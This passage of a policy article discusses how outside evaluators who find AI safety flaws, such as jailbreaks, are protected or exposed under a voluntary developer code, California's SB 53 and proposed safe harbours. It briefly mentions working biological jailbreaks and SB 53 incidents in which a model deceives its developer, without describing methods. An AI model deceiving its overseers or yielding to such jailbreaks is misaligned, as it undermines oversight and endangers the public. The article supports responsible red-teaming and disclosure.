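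Thirty working days is about six weeks, close to CERT/CC's 45 days and far shorter than the Frontier Model Forum's example of 12 months. The exception covers findings whose publication would materially increase a serious risk. A working biological jailbreak would surely qualify, but it would be harder to argue that M's name and failure rate do. An evaluator who plans to set a deadline should agree on it before testing begins, because the code doesn't count disclosure on a pre-agreed timetable as a threat.

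These promises bind only the companies that sign, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. They protect evaluators to whom a developer has given access under the code, but they don't clearly cover a journalist or somebody who finds M's weakness with an ordinary account.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is binding but offers outside evaluators less. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must report how far outside evaluators were involved. They can remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. SecureBio sets itself a similar rule for redacting findings.

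SB 53 doesn't require a developer to accept an outsider's report, reply to it or fix the weakness. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, and members of the public can report them too. However, the definition of these incidents mostly covers events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, along with certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Longpre and colleagues likewise define an incident as an event that has caused harm or broken a policy, and a flaw as a condition that makes such an event possible. M's 40 answers reveal a flaw, so the developer would probably have nothing to report unless someone is hurt.

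The law's whistleblower protection covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing these risks. They can take concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues without punishment. An outside evaluator isn't an employee, so this protection wouldn't stop M's developer from closing the evaluator's account or suing over a breach of its usage policy.

Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers and developers to close this gap with safe harbours, which are promises not to punish good-faith testing. They would protect only people who follow established good practice, and would word the protection so that no one escapes responsibility for harm. The same condition could apply to disclosure, so that a safe harbour protects an evaluator who tells the developer first and withholds the prompts and answers, but not one who posts a working biological jailbreak. It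 would need to cover people without institutional backing, such as the anonymous tester of Grok 4, who may have the least money to defend a lawsuit and no contract that tells them what they may publish.
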